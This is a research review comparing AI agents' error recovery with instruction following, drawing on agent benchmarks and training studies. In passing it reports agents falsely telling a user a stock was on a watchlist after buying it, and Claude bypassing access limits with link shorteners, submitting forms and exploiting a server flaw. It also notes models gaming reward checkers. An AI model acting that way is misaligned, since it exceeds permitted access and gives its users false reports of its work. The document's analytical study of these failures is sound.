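Agents that recover from errors more often also succeed at their tasks more often. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 runs in which agents operated websites and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and human researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help, usually within two or three steps.

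When the record showed agents noticing an error, they typically did so after about one step. The time they then took to correct it varied more. In 172 of the recoveries, the record showed no identifiable moment when the agent noticed the error. For instance, an agent might keep switching between two product pages for no reason and then go ahead with the purchase.

In successful runs, agents recovered from 71.9 per cent of their errors on average, compared with 37.8 per cent in failed runs. This does not show that the repairs caused the success, because easy tasks may make both more likely. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that repairs have no effect on the outcome:

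| Tasks | Errors repaired | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 80% |
| Hard | 30% | 20% |

Most successful runs would then come from easy tasks and most failed runs from hard ones. The average repair rate would be 70 per cent in successful runs and 40 per cent in failed ones, which is close to the real difference. Differences in ability between the models could have the same effect. On desktop and browser tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9 per cent of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6 per cent. A model that repairs more of its errors is likely to be better at the rest of the task too.

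Success may also partly imply recovery. If an error makes the task impossible until someone corrects it, every successful run that contains the error must also contain the repair. The average mixes such errors with ones that made no difference. Of the runs in which agents repaired none of their errors, 20.6 per cent still succeeded.

Agents succeeded in 60.0 per cent of runs when they repaired every error, but in only 18.0 per cent when they repaired some. This fits the earlier formula, in which a single unrepaired violation is enough to make a run fail. But a run needs at least two errors to count as partly repaired, so the partly repaired runs may simply have involved harder tasks.

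Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their repairs within a run. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type but only 47.5 per cent of later errors of other types. Again, a simpler explanation is that some types of error are easier to recover from every time they occur. To measure the effect of repair, researchers would have to copy a run at the moment of the error, correct the error in one copy and compare the outcomes, which Duan and colleagues did not do.

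### Is obeying a validator instruction following?

If an agent receives feedback from a validator to check authorization before reading a file, and then does so, it has corrected an error, which counts as self-refinement. But it has also followed an instruction, so self-refinement and instruction following seem to draw partly on the same ability.

Several of the results above suggest that using feedback depends partly on instruction following. Woo and colleagues state that their scores measure how models respond to guidance, not whether they can diagnose an error unaided. Guidance also worked better in a user message than in a tool's output. We would expect this if models treated guidance as an instruction, because they tend to give less weight to instructions in tool outputs. Jiang and colleagues list problems with instruction following among the likely reasons models fail to use feedback.

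An earlier method, DeCRIM (2024), relies on this overlap, using refinement to improve instruction following. It splits an instruction into separate constraints, has a critic model check the response against each one, and asks the original model to revise the response where it falls short.

Instruction following and self-refinement overlap, but they are different traits. At the start of a run, an agent may have to keep a dozen constraints in mind while it plans the task. A validator's message concerns one of them and arrives when that constraint matters. An agent can therefore be poor at following the initial instructions but good at responding to corrections. In Shin's file-checking test, for example, models given the default wording complied only after a correction.

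A model that ignored all instructions would also ignore the validator's feedback, so strong repair from explicit feedback can't fully replace instruction following. It can only replace the ability to remember and apply many constraints without a reminder. The gap between CCTU's two scores, SR − PSR, therefore partly reflects how well a model follows a new, specific instruction, because the validator detects the error and often does most of the diagnosis.

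Outside such a benchmark, feedback may not include instructions. After a server error, the agent has to decide whether it is worth trying again. If the clinic's agent reads the wrong patient's file, it gets no error message.

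## Failures that following instructions cannot prevent

Suppose the clinic's agent confirms authorization and calls `read_record` with the right patient number, but the server times out. The agent has followed both constraints but still has no date for the nurse. It has one call left, and the outcome depends on how it uses that call. In the earlier formula, such a failure lowers *s*, which limits even an agent that never breaks a constraint.

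Faulty tools are one source of such failures. The instructions themselves are another, because they can leave something out or be wrong.

### Faulty tools

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduce ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. They added five kinds of fault to working tools, always leaving at least one way to reach the right answer. The last column gives the average success rate of the 12 models they tested.

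| Fault | What goes wrong | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name | 42% |
| Invocation error | Software between the agent and the tool drops or alters part of the call | 26% |
| Execution failure | The tool receives a valid call but times out or crashes | 33% |
| Output drift | The right result arrives in an unexpected format | 58% |
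| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or contradictory results | 32% |

Specification drift is the clearest case of a failure that following instructions cannot prevent, since an agent that follows the outdated documentation exactly will make the call incorrectly. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved only 51.3 per cent of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3 per cent. On a sample of 200 tasks, the faults lowered five models' success rates by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points.

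After the first failed call, the agents tried the same tool again in 44 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on the model, and gave up immediately in fewer than 12 per cent. How often a model retried had little to do with its success. A retry makes sense after a timeout but achieves nothing if the tool no longer accepts the call. In almost half of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools intensively without recovering.

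Tian and colleagues then tested whether the agents lacked time or a diagnosis. When an agent failed one of the 200 tasks, they either told it what was wrong with the tools or gave it ten more rounds without any explanation. The explanation raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while the extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. Both gains are somewhat inflated because only failed runs got a second chance, so the score could only rise. This applies equally to both conditions, so the difference between them is still good evidence that the agents mainly lacked a diagnosis.

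This result is more encouraging than the one from *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, probably because a faulty tool tends to need a simpler remedy, such as a second call or a renamed field, than a hard problem does. However, Tian and colleagues could name each fault because they had planted it, whereas an agent's operator often learns of a fault only after the agent has failed.

### Error messages and corrupted results

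*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds nine kinds of fault to existing tests of customer-service agents and function calling. Six kinds produce an error message, such as a timeout or a server error, and prevent the call from running. The other three are silent. The call runs normally, but the agent receives a result with missing data, out-of-date data or values that are wrong by 10 to 25 per cent. Each call has a 40 per cent chance of a fault, with at most five random faults per run. Chen and colleagues describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail.

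Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, faulty tools lowered scores in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. The exception was a small model that appeared to improve on a set of only 50 airline tasks. Chance could explain that improvement and several of the smallest declines. Stronger models also had large declines. GLM-4.7, for example, solved 89.5 per cent of the telecom tasks with working tools and 68.4 per cent with faulty ones.

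Chen and colleagues tried two remedies, mainly on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The first was a recovery context, a block of text in the system prompt. It contained rules for handling failures, a list of alternative tools and estimates of how often runs had recovered from each type of error. The second was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for completing tasks despite faults. The model had the recovery context during this training, but they also tested it afterwards without the context. These are the success rates on 402 retail tasks that they had kept out of the training, in per cent:

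| Remedy | Working tools | Faulty tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 20.1 |
| Training only | 64.5 | 26.4 |
| Recovery context only | 65.3 | 36.9 |
| Both | 63.9 | 40.8 |

The recovery context raised success with faulty tools by 16.8 points, training raised it by 6.3, and the two together raised it by 20.7. Even with both, the faults lowered the model's success by 23 points. Two standard training methods without the recovery context changed success with faulty tools by no more than a point.

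The training also included tasks that the faults had made impossible, where the right response was to stop and tell someone. But the reward gave no credit for doing so, so the experiment shows little about whether a model can learn when to stop.

### Missing or unclear instructions

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents when the tools work but the instructions are incomplete. The researchers took 48 tasks with full instructions and wrote six weaker versions of each, in which the goal, the context (such as which file or data source to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in four scaffolds, making 20,160 runs in all.

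Completion means that the agent finished the intended task. Compliance means that it kept to all the original constraints, including any that the weaker version had removed. Success requires both. These are the averages, in per cent:

| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
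| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Omitting a constraint rather than stating it ambiguously raised completion by 5.2 points but lowered compliance by 41.9 points. Every run that completed a task with a missing constraint also violated that task's original constraints. Instruction following covers only stated constraints, so an agent could follow instructions perfectly and still have a success rate of zero on these tasks.

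The zero partly reflects how the benchmark works. Many of its constraints forbid access to protected information. When the prohibition is removed, the agent still has the tools to reach that information and little reason to guess that it shouldn't use them. In SWE-Gate, by contrast, GPT-5.5 often met constraints that the prompt omitted, probably because a competent programmer would satisfy many of them without a reminder.

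An agent can recognize a missing goal more easily than a missing constraint, and it can then ask for it. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked for information, they substituted the average result of the same model and scaffold with full instructions. This raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when a constraint was missing. The estimate assumes that the user would supply everything the agent needed, so it probably overstates even the small gain for constraints.

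A missing constraint resembles a silent error because nothing in the run alerts the agent to it. Self-refinement alone doesn't help either. The agent would need feedback that reflects the constraint, such as an error from a validator that blocks access to a patient's file even though the clinic forgot to include the rule in the prompt.

How well a model followed complete instructions was also a poor predictor of how well it handled incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth on average across the six weaker versions of the instructions.

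### Wrong instructions

An instruction can also be complete and clear but wrong. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy et al., 2026) tested five models on repairing 538 faulty Python programs. Each program came with a correct account of the bug, a confident but wrong one, or none. One program, for example, crashed because of a misspelled method name, but the wrong instruction attributed the bug to a different method and required a change there.

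Jaiswal and colleagues counted how many programs passed all their tests under the correct and the wrong instructions. Their counts correspond to these pass rates, in per cent:

| Model | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3 | 85.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8 | 58.2 |
| GLM-5 | 86.6 | 56.1 |

The wrong instructions clearly hurt every model's performance. The three open models, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-5, did worse with them than with no instructions. A model that followed them more faithfully would presumably have done even worse.

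Jaiswal and colleagues' term for this behaviour, "blind obedience", is too strong. Despite the wrong instruction, every model passed the tests on more than half of the programs, which it could hardly have done without fixing the real bug. GPT-5.3 Codex's score fell by only 11 points.

They also report that the models recognized the instructions as wrong and followed them anyway. The models usually classified the wrong instructions as incorrect, but in a separate call after they had written the code. The question also invited them to doubt the instruction, which the repair task did not. The result therefore shows that the models could have detected the mistake if asked, but not that they had detected it while writing the code. This resembles Tsui's blind spot, where models overlooked errors that they were able to correct.

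Jaiswal and colleagues ran further experiments on the programs that a wrong instruction had made worse. In each of five more rounds, the model received a new wrong instruction and a test that its current program failed. The failing tests contradicted the instructions, but models did not become more likely to recover in later rounds. The researchers then stopped the wrong instructions and gave the models five rounds to repair the programs with only the failing tests as feedback, but most of the programs still failed.

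Jaiswal and colleagues describe this damage as irrecoverable, but their experiment can't establish that. The programs that reached the last stage were probably harder than average, because the model had already failed on them in several rounds. The models also worked with little or no reasoning and a limit of 5,000 tokens per call. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, most models used up the limit before producing any code. Above all, the models had to continue from the damaged version, whereas a coding agent in ordinary use could discard its changes and go back to the original file.

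### Rules for handling failures

Someone who thinks instruction following is enough could reply that instructions can cover failures too. The clinic could add a rule to the system prompt telling the agent to retry `read_record` once if it times out, and to tell the nurse if the retry fails. An agent that obeys this rule recovers from the timeout by following instructions.

The recovery context in Bench2Robust comes close to a test of this reply, because it includes rules of the same kind. One requires the agent to retry a failed tool at least once before it tries anything else. Another allows it to hand the case over only after it has exhausted retries and alternatives. The effect depended heavily on the fault. These are Qwen3-4B's success rates, in per cent:

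| Fault | No remedy | Recovery context | Context and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Rate limit | 15.2 | 33.1 | 40.5 |
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Malformed response | 11.5 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Authorization error | 13.5 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| Changed data format | 14.9 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Missing data (silent) | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Out-of-date data (silent) | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
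| False values (silent) | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

The context helped most with timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, where it raised success by 18 to 25 points. For out-of-date data it added less than 3 points, and for false values success fell by 4.6. A rule that begins "if the call fails" can't help an agent that sees no failure. The context also required the agent to confirm every field from actual tool responses before an irreversible action, but a false price passes that check because it came from a tool. The 4.6-point fall may be chance, but there is no sign that the rules helped with false values.

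Training made up for some of this, adding 10.5 points for false values over the context alone. Silent faults also did less damage to begin with, probably because the call still ran and only the reported result was wrong. For example, when an agent cancelled an order and received a false refund amount, the cancellation still went through.

Some of the benefit also came from experience that nobody could have written down beforehand. On the full set of 1,339 retail tasks, the rules and the list of alternative tools raised the success rate from 23.2 to 33.7 per cent. Adding estimates from earlier runs raised it to 37.8 per cent, and updating those estimates after every new run raised it to 41.6 per cent. The updates used the benchmark's record of whether each run had succeeded, which an agent in ordinary use may never receive.

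Rules could also cover some faulty instructions. The clinic might require its agent to ask whenever a constraint is ambiguous, but this would not help when the prompt omits a constraint. A rule for wrong instructions looks more promising, since the models in the Python experiments usually recognized them when asked, but Jaiswal and colleagues did not test such a rule. The rule would also have to specify when the agent may depart from an instruction, and the agent would still have to judge whether a given case qualifies.

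Developers have begun to ask for this kind of judgment explicitly. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI calls for good judgment in situations that the instructions don't explicitly address, within the limits of human intent and oversight. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the new guidance, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

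## Errors that cannot be repaired afterwards

Self-refinement can't fully replace instruction following either. An agent may make an error that no action can undo, fail to notice an error, or do harm before it repairs one. For example, if the clinic's agent shows a file to a nurse who has no right to see it, no later tool call can undo the disclosure.

### What an agent can undo

In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that preceded it. *POLAR* (2026), a method for judging the risk of an agent's tool calls, builds on this definition. By this standard, reversibility depends on the available tools as well as the action. An agent can reverse a deletion if it has a tool that restores backups, but otherwise it can't.

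*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the outside world. The surrounding program can always return the context to an earlier point by deleting the latest messages, but it can undo only some changes to the world. For example, deleting a sent email from the prompt does not remove it from the recipient's inbox.

An agent may also restore the earlier state too late. Suppose the clinic's agent deletes an allergy from a patient's file and puts it back an hour later. The file is correct again, but a doctor may have prescribed a drug the patient is allergic to in the meantime. Faster repair would shorten the period of risk, while following a rule against deleting allergies would prevent it.

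CCTU mostly avoids these problems because its validator blocks violating calls before the tools run. A benchmark has to let errors take effect to measure how well agents recover from them.

### Recovery from real errors

In SecondChance, released in November 2026, Dokme and colleagues had ten open-weight models attempt 487 tasks from three existing benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent serves a simulated telecom or banking customer. In BFCL, it carries out a series of scripted requests, and in AppWorld it uses personal apps. The researchers screened the runs for errors that left something to repair and selected 129: 38 from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld. Nobody planted these errors, and the agent usually gets no sign that it has made one. When it enables roaming on the wrong phone line, for instance, the tool reports success.

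For each error, the researchers restored the conversation and the environment to the moment just after it and had 12 models continue from there. Each model did so with four levels of help:

- no help
- a notice that an earlier action was a mistake
- the notice and the location of the action
- repair guidance, which also explains what the action changed, how to undo it if there is a verified way, and when to involve the user

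Two of the models, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini, did not attempt the AppWorld errors. That made 5,760 continuations in total.

An error counts as corrected if the agent has undone it by the end of the run. Complete recovery also requires the agent to finish the task without damaging anything that it should have left alone. If there is a customer, the agent must also achieve the customer's goal, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error. These are the results, in per cent:

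| Help | GPT-6.1-sol, corrected | GPT-6.1-sol, complete recovery | Other 11 models, corrected | Other 11 models, complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Notice | 21 | 15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Location | 27 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Repair guidance | 43 | 27 | 8.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-6.1-sol was by far the best model, but the comparison slightly overstates its lead because most of the other models also faced the AppWorld errors. Telling those models that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference. They rarely corrected the faulty step even when it was visible in the conversation and marked as wrong. Repair guidance helped much more, which fits the earlier finding that agents with faulty tools gained far more from a diagnosis than from extra time.

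Correcting an error often wasn't enough for a complete recovery. With repair guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors in τ²-bench but never achieved the customer's goal, so it had no complete recoveries. In a smaller test on BFCL, the researchers gave the models the exact calls that would undo the error. This raised the correction rate by 14.4 points over repair guidance, but the complete recovery rate by only 3.3 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

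Agents also undid their own corrections in 13 of the 84 BFCL runs in which a model with repair guidance had corrected the error. Even when the researchers corrected the error themselves before the model continued, the model reversed the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

Ordinary task scores can miss unrepaired errors. In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the benchmark's own test of success, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

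The recovery rates are low partly because 15 of the 129 errors chosen were impossible to fix and another 57 had no known fix. GPT-6.1-sol was tested on 37 errors with a demonstrated fix, and it recovered from about a third of them without help and 54 per cent with repair guidance. These errors were relatively simple, typically involving a single field, so recovery rates may be lower for other fixable errors.

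Most continuations began with another model's error. This could make recovery harder, because the agent has to continue a plan it did not make, or easier, because a model that misread the customer's request may well misread it again, while a different model might not. Several models ran with reasoning off or, like GPT-6.1-sol, set low, and each model had only one run per error and level of help. The results are therefore better evidence of how much help these agents needed than of the best recovery rate they could achieve.

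### Points of no return

Some errors become permanent immediately, while others might stay repairable for several steps. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 BFCL runs state by state to find when repair became impossible. To identify the action responsible, they had to find a working route to the correct state just before it and prove that no such route existed just after it.

The researchers found nine runs in which repair became impossible, and in each one the error itself made it so. The agent had to avoid the call in those runs, because noticing the error sooner would not have helped. In another 14 runs the error was still fixable at the end, and in seven others the researchers could not determine whether or when repair became impossible.

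In one case, a user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's shares to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share and then told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system could cancel the order but not remove it from the order book, so the agent could not restore the original state.

This is a strict standard of repair. A user might well be satisfied with a cancelled order, particularly if it had not gone through. The simulation is simpler than many real services, where it may be possible to repair an error for a limited time, such as until a parcel leaves the warehouse. Quick detection would matter more there than it did in these nine runs.

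Of the 72 errors whose status the researchers could settle, about one in five was impossible to fix. This happens to match the value of *q* in the earlier calculation, but it doesn't show how common irreversible errors are in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose a varied set of errors.

### Telling the user

Even if an agent can't undo an error, it can tell the user, who may be able to limit the damage. For example, the person who asked for a watchlist could have cancelled the order, but the agent's false report gave them no reason to look for an order.

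Dokme and colleagues tested models on τ²-bench errors that had a demonstrated fix. Without repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74 per cent of its runs. No other model did so in more than 6 per cent, even after being told it had made a mistake. With repair guidance, the small model gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61 per cent of its runs but corrected it in none of them, so a model can be honest about an error without being able to fix it.

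SecondChance lets an agent fix an error first and tell the customer afterwards, since the fix restores something that already belonged to the customer. A stricter rule would require the agent to explain the error and get the customer's agreement first. In repeated runs where GPT-6.1-sol knew the location of the error, it completed 32 of 54 recoveries under the lenient rule but only two under the strict one. Complete recoveries also took longer with repair guidance, which included an instruction to ask first. They took a median of 15 calls, compared with 11 without guidance.

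Telling the user afterwards is much less useful if the action was irreversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could refer to more than one record. In one set of runs in which Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, its final message mentioned the other possible record 63 per cent of the time, but by then the cancellation had gone through. It could have prevented the error by asking which record the user meant before cancelling, although some agents in the study made the opposite mistake and asked when nothing was unclear.

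### How a retry can charge a customer twice

When the clinic's `read_record` call timed out, the agent could safely repeat it, because reading a file twice changes nothing. Retrying a payment may not be safe. Suppose an agent renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never reached the service. If it tries again, the customer pays $2,400 in total.

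*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle a lost confirmation in 12 workflows, including payments, messages and database changes. It ran each workflow in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation lost. In the main experiment, which used two small Llama models, agents succeeded in 83.54 per cent of the normal runs. Where the normal run succeeded, the paired run with the lost confirmation also succeeded in 46.72 per cent of cases. A run with a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, did not count as a success.

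The condition on the normal run separates recovery from basic competence. If an agent can't complete a workflow even when every tool works, its failure under a fault is not evidence about its ability to recover.

Blind retries, which repeat a failed call up to three times, produced duplicate effects in 53.33 per cent of trials. A larger commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did no better. With blind retries, it completed 81.04 per cent of the normal runs but recovered in 21.08 per cent of the matching runs with the fault. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that recovery rate is wide, from about 3 to 44 per cent, because there were only 12 workflows.

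Sah and colleagues fixed the recovery method in advance, so these figures are better evidence about the methods than about the models' judgment. The table shows the recovery rates, in per cent, of Gemini 3.8 Flash and another commercial model, GLM-5.2, on four of the workflows. The runs differ in when the fault occurred.

| Recovery method | Before any change | Partway through | After the change, confirmation lost |
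|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 77.2 | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| Retry with an identifying key | 77.4 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Check, then retry if needed | 76.9 | 25.9 | 75.0 |

Blind retry worked about as well as the alternatives when nothing had changed yet, but when the change had already gone through, it did much worse than checking first. Checking helped less with half-finished changes. It rescued only one of the four workflows, because in the other three the agent knew what had gone wrong but had no permitted way to fix it.

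An idempotency key identifies a request so that the service can recognize a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice. The key made little difference on these four workflows because it works only if the service checks it. When Sah and colleagues added that check to all 12 workflows, the two commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33.20 to 97.24 per cent and the duplicates disappeared. Changing the services therefore fixed most of a problem that neither careful instruction following nor persistent retrying had solved. When an operator can't change an outside service, the agent needs to check whether the earlier request went through before it tries again.

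### When an agent should stop

Sometimes a tool's feedback means that the agent shouldn't finish the task. If `check_authorization` returns no, the clinic's agent should leave the file closed and tell the nurse. A persistent agent could treat the refusal as another obstacle and try a different staff number. If this worked, the nurse would get the correct date, and the run would look like a successful repair to anyone who checked only the answer.

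Agents vary widely in how well they respect limits of this kind. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found adherence rates between 34.4 and 86.7 per cent across eight models. Agents also work around restrictions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude got past a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. In other cases, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

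Anthropic reports that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. These individual examples don't establish how often Claude behaves this way, but they show why a workaround is a poor substitute for keeping to a limit. An agent may be unable to withdraw a form once it has reached another organization. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which protects outside websites whether or not the model has learned to keep to limits.

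An agent can also do damage by trying to repair work that was already correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that users had falsely accused of making a mistake. Some admitted to errors they had not made, then reversed or deleted correct work. The safeguards tested on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 included a written rule and a gate in the surrounding software. The rule required the agent to have new evidence, which it could check in its workspace, before undoing verified work. The gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time.

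The gate reduced this over-correction by about 72 per cent and the written rule by about 69 per cent, even though the rule worked only if the agent obeyed it. Here, following an instruction protected against harmful self-refinement almost as well as a technical barrier did. The gate is still the safer choice for an action that nobody can undo, because it doesn't depend on the agent following the rule.

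### Checking before acting

An agent can use its ability to revise before it acts, and might find that the next step is both risky and irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, gives credit for declining such a step, asking for confirmation, or completing only the safe parts of the task. It gives no credit if the agent tried to carry out the action and failed for some other reason. *POLAR* works out how to undo an action before anyone approves it, so that the person deciding can see whether the action is reversible.

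*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate check for errors that are harder to spot. The agent writes a short program that calls several tools, and it may run the program only once. Before the run, a language model turns the task and the tool documentation into a checklist. The checklist covers whether the program uses the right tools, calls them correctly, takes its data from real sources and returns the required kind of answer. The model then scores the draft from 1 to 10 and explains which items failed, and the agent revises the draft. This repeats for up to five rounds or until a draft scores 10, and the agent then runs the highest-scoring draft.

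In one example, the agent has to book a hotel with a gym but no pool. Its first draft passes "-pool" to the booking tool, which doesn't support exclusions. The program would run without an error message and could return the wrong hotel. The checklist catches the mistake, and the second draft requests a gym and then filters out the hotels with pools.

LeVine and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives on M3ToolEval, a benchmark of tasks that mostly require several connected tool calls. These are the average success rates of seven models, in per cent:

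| Method | Runs the program while revising | Success |
|---|---|---|
| First draft only | No | 62 |
| Unstructured self-criticism | No | 64 |
| Revision after seeing the result | Yes | 74 |
| Same checklist for every task | No | 78 |
| RubricRefine | No | 86 |

RubricRefine did better than a method that could run the program and learn from the result. According to LeVine and colleagues, this is because most of the errors were silent. The other method revised the program when it crashed, but many wrong programs ran to the end without an error message. Unstructured self-criticism brought only a small gain, which also shows that the agent needed specific items to check when it reviewed its work.

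On AppWorld, where agents had up to eight turns, those that used RubricRefine to check each piece of code before running it still outperformed those that didn't. The check made no difference on a benchmark of mostly single tool calls, where there are few connections between tools to get wrong.

In the earlier formula, catching a bad call in the draft lowers the violation rate *v*, because a call that is never made breaks no constraint. The repair rate *r* stays the same. An agent that is good at revision can therefore become more reliable even where errors are irreversible, provided that it revises before making the call.

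The method depends heavily on accurate documentation. When LeVine and colleagues shortened the tool descriptions, GPT-4o still did better with the check than without it. But when they replaced the tools' argument names with wrong ones, the check lowered its success rate from 60.0 to 42.1 per cent. The checklist included the wrong names as requirements, so the agent rewrote correct calls to match them. The check also can't detect conditions that are visible only once the program runs, such as an expired login.

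RubricRefine is also slow. With GPT-4.1, it took an average of 30.0 seconds per task, compared with 3.1 seconds for the method that ran the program and revised it afterwards. Its success rate was 85 per cent, against 75 per cent for the faster method. That improvement justifies the extra 27 seconds for a payment or a deletion, but not for a lookup that the agent can repeat without harm. However, the experiments measured correct answers rather than damage avoided, so they don't show how many irreversible errors the extra time would prevent.

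## How training and longer reasoning change each trait

A developer can lower an agent's violation rate *v* or raise its repair rate *r* by training the model. Most of the methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewarding only one trait may leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

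### Training a model to keep constraints

Reinforcement learning suits constraints that a program can check, because the checker can also supply the reward. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models improved by more than 20 per cent on IFEval when given 64 tries at each prompt instead of one. They could often write a compliant answer but didn't do so reliably. That is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to work, since it makes such answers more common.

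Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on ordinary requests with one or more constraints attached, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and the reward added up the constraints that the answer met. To test whether the skill carried over, they wrote IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts with 58 types of constraint not used in training, such as using two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50 per cent on it.

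These results are percentages for an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and answer quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on constraints alone greatly improved compliance, including with unfamiliar constraints, but lowered the quality of the answers. In an extreme case, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices and include certain words in its reply. It kept repeating the required words and never solved the problem.

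Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second model that rated each answer's general quality. A compliant answer earned an extra point if the rating was high and lost half a point if it wasn't. This restored most of the quality but erased about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench.

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFBench never combines more than two. Training on limits outside the tested range, such as 20 to 40 sentences when the test asked for 1 to 20, worked less well than training on a range that included the tested values. An agent trained only with high caps on tool calls might therefore struggle with the clinic's cap of three, although these experiments involved no tools.

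Later work has tried to stop models from exploiting the checker. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added a module that checks whether an answer serves the user's intent. It also included trap instructions designed to trigger shortcuts, so that the developer can see when the model takes one.

### Training a model to repair errors

One way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it to imitate examples of wrong answers paired with corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found two problems with this method. The mistakes in the examples came from an earlier version of the model and differed from those it made after training. The model also tended to learn to write a good first answer and then leave it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the second problem too, because a model can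 get just as much reward on its training problems by answering correctly the first time.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written, so that there are still errors to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus:

bonus = α × (reward of second attempt − reward of first attempt)

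Changing a wrong answer to a right one therefore earns extra, and spoiling a right answer costs extra. All the attempts come from the model itself. In mathematics, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 500 problems without telling it whether its first answer was right. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 |
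| First attempt only | 61.8 | 59.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |

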